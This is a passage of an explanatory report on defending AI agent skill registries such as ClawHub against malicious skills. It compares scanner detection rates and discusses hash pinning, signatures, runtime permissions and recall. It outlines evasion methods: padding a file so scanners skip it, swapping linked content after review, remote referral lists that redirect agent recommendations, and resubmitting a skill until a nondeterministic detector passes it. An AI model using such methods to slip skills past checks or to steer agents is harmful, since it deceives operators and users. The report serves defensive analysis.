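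These rates don't describe the whole registry. The pool contains fewer than one in 200 of the skills all three scanners covered, and it leaves out every skill published or updated after 20 March. More than half of the June listings were newer than that. The weighting corrects for how Xiong and Zhang sampled the pool, but not for how they formed it. The reviewers looked for any serious concern, including privacy problems, so 61.06% is not the share of malicious skills the scanner catches.

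### Six detectors tested on malicious skills

In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (November 2026), Yang, Ying and colleagues tested whether detectors block skills written to cause harm. They tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. Four of the detectors can use a language model, and they tried each of these with three different models.

| Detector | Registry that uses it | Malicious skills blocked | Harmless skills blocked |
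|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static rules | ClawHub | 7.4% | 0% |
| SkillSpector, with a language model | ClawHub, SkillMD | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | ClawHub | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
| skill-scanner, with a language model | SkillMD | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| skillscan-security | None | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| skill-vetter | None | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

The 7.4% figure understates ClawHub's protection. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub's static rules are only one input to a wider review and don't block a skill by themselves.

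Most of the other detectors did much better in this test than ClawHub's scanners did in Xiong and Zhang's audit, but this test was probably easier. Researchers had constructed 643 of the 886 malicious skills, and detectors tended to score lower on real ones. Yang and colleagues also left out real skills whose intent was unclear or that were risky without being malicious, which a registry also has to decide how to handle.

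Researchers don't always agree on which skills are malicious. Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 skills that *Do Not Mention This to the User* had confirmed as malicious and agreed on 95. They also removed duplicates from the 703 real skills labeled malicious in MalSkillBench, which left 193, and judged 148 of these malicious.

Ordinary access to passwords or settings often caused false alarms. One detector blocked a phone-calling skill because it sent an access key to the same calling service that had issued the key. Detectors that use a language model often identified the harmful part of a skill but approved the skill anyway. For instance, skill-vetter sometimes classified an instruction to run an outside script as harmless because the skill itself contained no code.

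Verdicts could also change from one run to the next. When Yang and colleagues ran the detectors three times on one set of real skills, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3% of them and SkillSpector on 57.4%. A publisher who resubmits the same malicious skill may therefore eventually get it past a detector.

When skill-vetter ran on GPT-5.4, revised instructions cut its false alarms on 150 harmless skills from about 66 to 9, and its misses on 150 malicious ones from about 11 to 6. But on a benchmark that Yang and colleagues had not used to develop the revision, skill-vetter running on Qwen3.6 still missed about 114 of 154 malicious skills.

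### Why most flagged skills are harmless

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms if harmful skills are rare. Suppose one skill in 500 is harmful, and a scanner catches 60% of harmful skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In a registry of 50,000 skills, it flags 60 of the 100 harmful skills and 2,495 of the 49,900 harmless ones, so about 2% of the flagged skills are harmful.

Catching more harmful skills hardly raises the share of flagged skills that are harmful. The best-balanced result in the study by Yang and colleagues was 93.0% detection with 6.3% false alarms. At those rates, just under 3% of flagged skills would be harmful. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.5% in the original example would raise that share to 19%. A clean verdict in the original example lowers the chance that a skill is harmful only from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 1,200.

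Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's published reports on 84,560 ClawHub skills, and 45.8% of the reports contained advice not to install the skill. Following this advice would deprive an operator of nearly half the registry, including many useful skills, but an operator who ignored it because it is so often wrong could miss a real attack.

Scanning can be cheap. At the prices Yang and colleagues give, scanning 85,000 skills once with skill-vetter would cost about $100 using Qwen3.6 and $43,000 using GPT-5.4. Human review is harder to scale. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 2,555 flagged skills in the example would need about 426 hours, and new listings and updates would add more.

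### Content that changes after the check

Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026, although ClawHub was already scanning submissions. One had a malicious command at the start of a file, followed by 22 megabytes of padding that made the file too large for many scanners to process.

Another skill, money-radar, recommended banks and brokerages. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website and told the agent to use the referral links in the list. The publisher could change what agents recommended, and who earned the commission, without changing the skill. A scanner could have fetched the list too, but it couldn't have detected changes the publisher made after the scan.

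AIR's fake skill exploited the same gap. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, explains that AIR changed the content behind a link after the skill had passed the checks. Daily rescans would catch changes to the listed files, but a website can still show the scanner a harmless page and agents a different one. Preventing this requires limits on what a skill can fetch or do when it runs.

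### Fixed versions and signatures

Operators can see ClawHub's verdict on a skill when they install it. Verdicts range from "Pass" to "Malicious", and a separate risk level shows how much power the skill has. OpenClaw warns that a "Pass" does not guarantee that the skill is safe. Other providers leave more of the checking to customers. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), Anthropic scans add-ons for malicious code only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats.

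An operator can also accept one version of a skill and refuse later changes until someone has reviewed them. Jiang and colleagues recommend this so that a compromised update doesn't automatically reach every user. The software can enforce it with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the files, which changes if anyone edits them.

Alfred and Bob (2026) describe a small test at the firm Workloft in *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash*. They recorded fingerprints for 60 skills, plugins and local software packages, and set up a daily check for differences. The check gave the right result in all ten test cases. Seven involved suspicious changes, such as one extra line in a skill's instructions, and the other three were a deleted skill, a harmless new skill and no change. Workloft's existing scanner missed all six of the suspicious changes they tried it on.

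This is good evidence that fingerprints detect changes to stored files, as intended. But they would not have detected a change to money-radar's product list, and they don't protect against a version that was already malicious when it was accepted. A skill may also install other software whose version isn't fixed. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills that declared dependencies on other software, and 99% of those skills left the version of at least one dependency unfixed.

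Workloft also waits 14 days before it trusts a changed skill, unless someone gives a written reason for an exception. This gives others time to discover a malicious update, but it can delay a security fix just as long. The wait helps only if someone examines the update during those 14 days.

Requiring a wait before installing new skills would slow the spread of useful skills as well as harmful ones. Suppose each adopter of a skill recruits two others after an average of two days, so ten rounds of recruitment take 20 days. If every new adopter first waits 14 days, ten rounds take 160 days. The reproduction number is still 2, so a harmful skill eventually spreads as widely unless someone stops it in the meantime.

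A publisher can sign a skill with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can then check that the file came from the holder of that key and that nobody has altered it since. Signatures would expose a tampered copy or a forged record of origin, but they would not have stopped the ClawHavoc accounts from signing their own malware.

A registry can also sign skills it has checked itself. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a registry that already does this as proof that the method is practical, though not as evidence that it reduces harm. The signature is only as reliable as the check behind it, and a registry that admits only approved skills will offer fewer skills.

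Operators can also use a scanner at this stage, with stricter rules than a registry would choose. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, an earlier Workloft test, Alfred and Bob (2026) set SkillSpector to block any skill with a serious finding. It stopped nine of ten malicious skills they had written. But it also produced 276 serious findings on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. Alfred and Bob read all the findings, found none that were malicious, and classed 269 as false alarms.

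### Limits while a skill runs

If a skill can't read passwords or contact unknown websites, it can do less damage even when every earlier check has failed. The skill format has a field in which an author can list the tools a skill uses, but Pandey and colleagues point out that this field doesn't limit the skill to those tools in at least one major agent. It lets the skill use the listed tools without asking the operator, and every other tool stays available.

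Few skill authors fill in the field, and their entries are often wrong. Among 6,061 skills with readable metadata, 12.7% listed any tools. Of these, 59% left out something the skill appeared able to do, and 39% listed something it didn't appear to need. Listing an unneeded tool removes a confirmation prompt for no benefit. Authors also can't use the field to declare access to passwords. The figures come from a scanner built by Metano Labs, where three of the five researchers work, and no outside group has validated its labels.

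*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a list of permissions that the host enforces while the skill runs. Each entry names a capability and can narrow it, for example by allowing access only to files in the current project. But about half the skills that Pandey and colleagues examined appeared to run commands, and a command can often read files or use the network. A host that allows commands therefore has to restrict what they can reach.

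Strict limits would also stop many legitimate skills from working. About 31% of the skills appeared to need outgoing network access, but only 6.3% appeared to combine it with access to passwords or keys. Requiring approval for that combination would affect far fewer skills than blocking all outgoing network access, and would still cover a common way to steal credentials.

A little evidence suggests that limits can contain an attack. When Pandey and colleagues ran almost all of the skills in sandboxes without open internet access, three runs tried to send data out in a way that looked like theft. But one short run is a poor test of how a skill will behave later. Only about one skill in twelve ran a command, although half appeared able to. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend continued monitoring for unexpected behaviour, which can also detect changes in content from outside. At this stage,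 an operator can also add a warning to the agent's standing instructions, but nobody has tested the most successful warning against a harmful skill.

### Removal without recall

According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, signed-in users can report harmful skills to the ClawHub registry, which can hide or withdraw listings and ban publishers. The registry also accepts appeals and can restore a listing that was flagged by mistake.

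OpenClaw deleted all five skills that Unit 42 reported and banned the accounts. But removal depended on someone finding and reporting the skills. JFrog had publicly described the one with the padded file in March, and people could still download it in mid-May.

Deleting a listing does nothing to copies that agents already have. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that the standard has no way to send a withdrawal notice to an installed copy. A recall system could have agents regularly check their skills against a list of harmful versions and disable any matches. It would miss edited copies with different fingerprints, and agents that never checked the list. Some skills can also change an agent's other files, so disabling them might not undo the damage.

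No study has measured how many harmful copies such a recall would reach. The modelled cuts in transmission on Moltbook can't be used to estimate that number, because they concern mentions rather than copies and are based on doubtful starting values.

A recall could also disable harmless skills by mistake, and agents that rely on them could then fail mid-task. If ClawHub automatically recalled every skill that a scanner flagged, a false-alarm rate of 5% would disable about 3,400 harmless skills in a registry of 68,000. Having a person confirm each recall would prevent many of these errors, but harmful copies would keep running until the recall was confirmed.

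### Who sets the rules

ClawHub itself decides what to list, which scanners to use and how to handle appeals. Its audits mainly check whether a skill's contents and requested access match its description, so a powerful skill can pass if its author is open about what it does. Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries also show which version a reviewer or scanner examined, when, and how, and that they keep "not checked" separate from "clean". OpenClaw has published some of what outsiders need to test its methods. Its *ClawScan* (2026) is an open-source program that runs several scanners on a skill and compares their performance on benchmarks.

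The skill format has a separate standard. Anthropic controlled it until 22 October 2026, then gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic had co-founded the Agentic AI Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), the transfer covers the name, logo, website address and GitHub organisation. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the standard as individuals.

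The proposed roadmap includes numbered releases of the standard, a formal process for changing it, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) points out that the specification previously had no version number, so developers couldn't state which version their software followed.

More than 70 agent platforms support the format, so a change to the standard could reach many agents. Pandey and colleagues count four proposals in the standard's public repository to add fields for declaring permissions or access to passwords. Registries could check these fields, but the fields would protect operators only if agent software enforced them. A recall system would also need changes to both the standard and the software.

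The foundation doesn't run ClawHub or decide which skills it lists. Its security guidance could influence registries, but the announcement doesn't require scanning or set a deadline for removing harmful skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that a stricter rule, requiring operators to approve each new version of a skill, would take away the effortless updates that make skills attractive.
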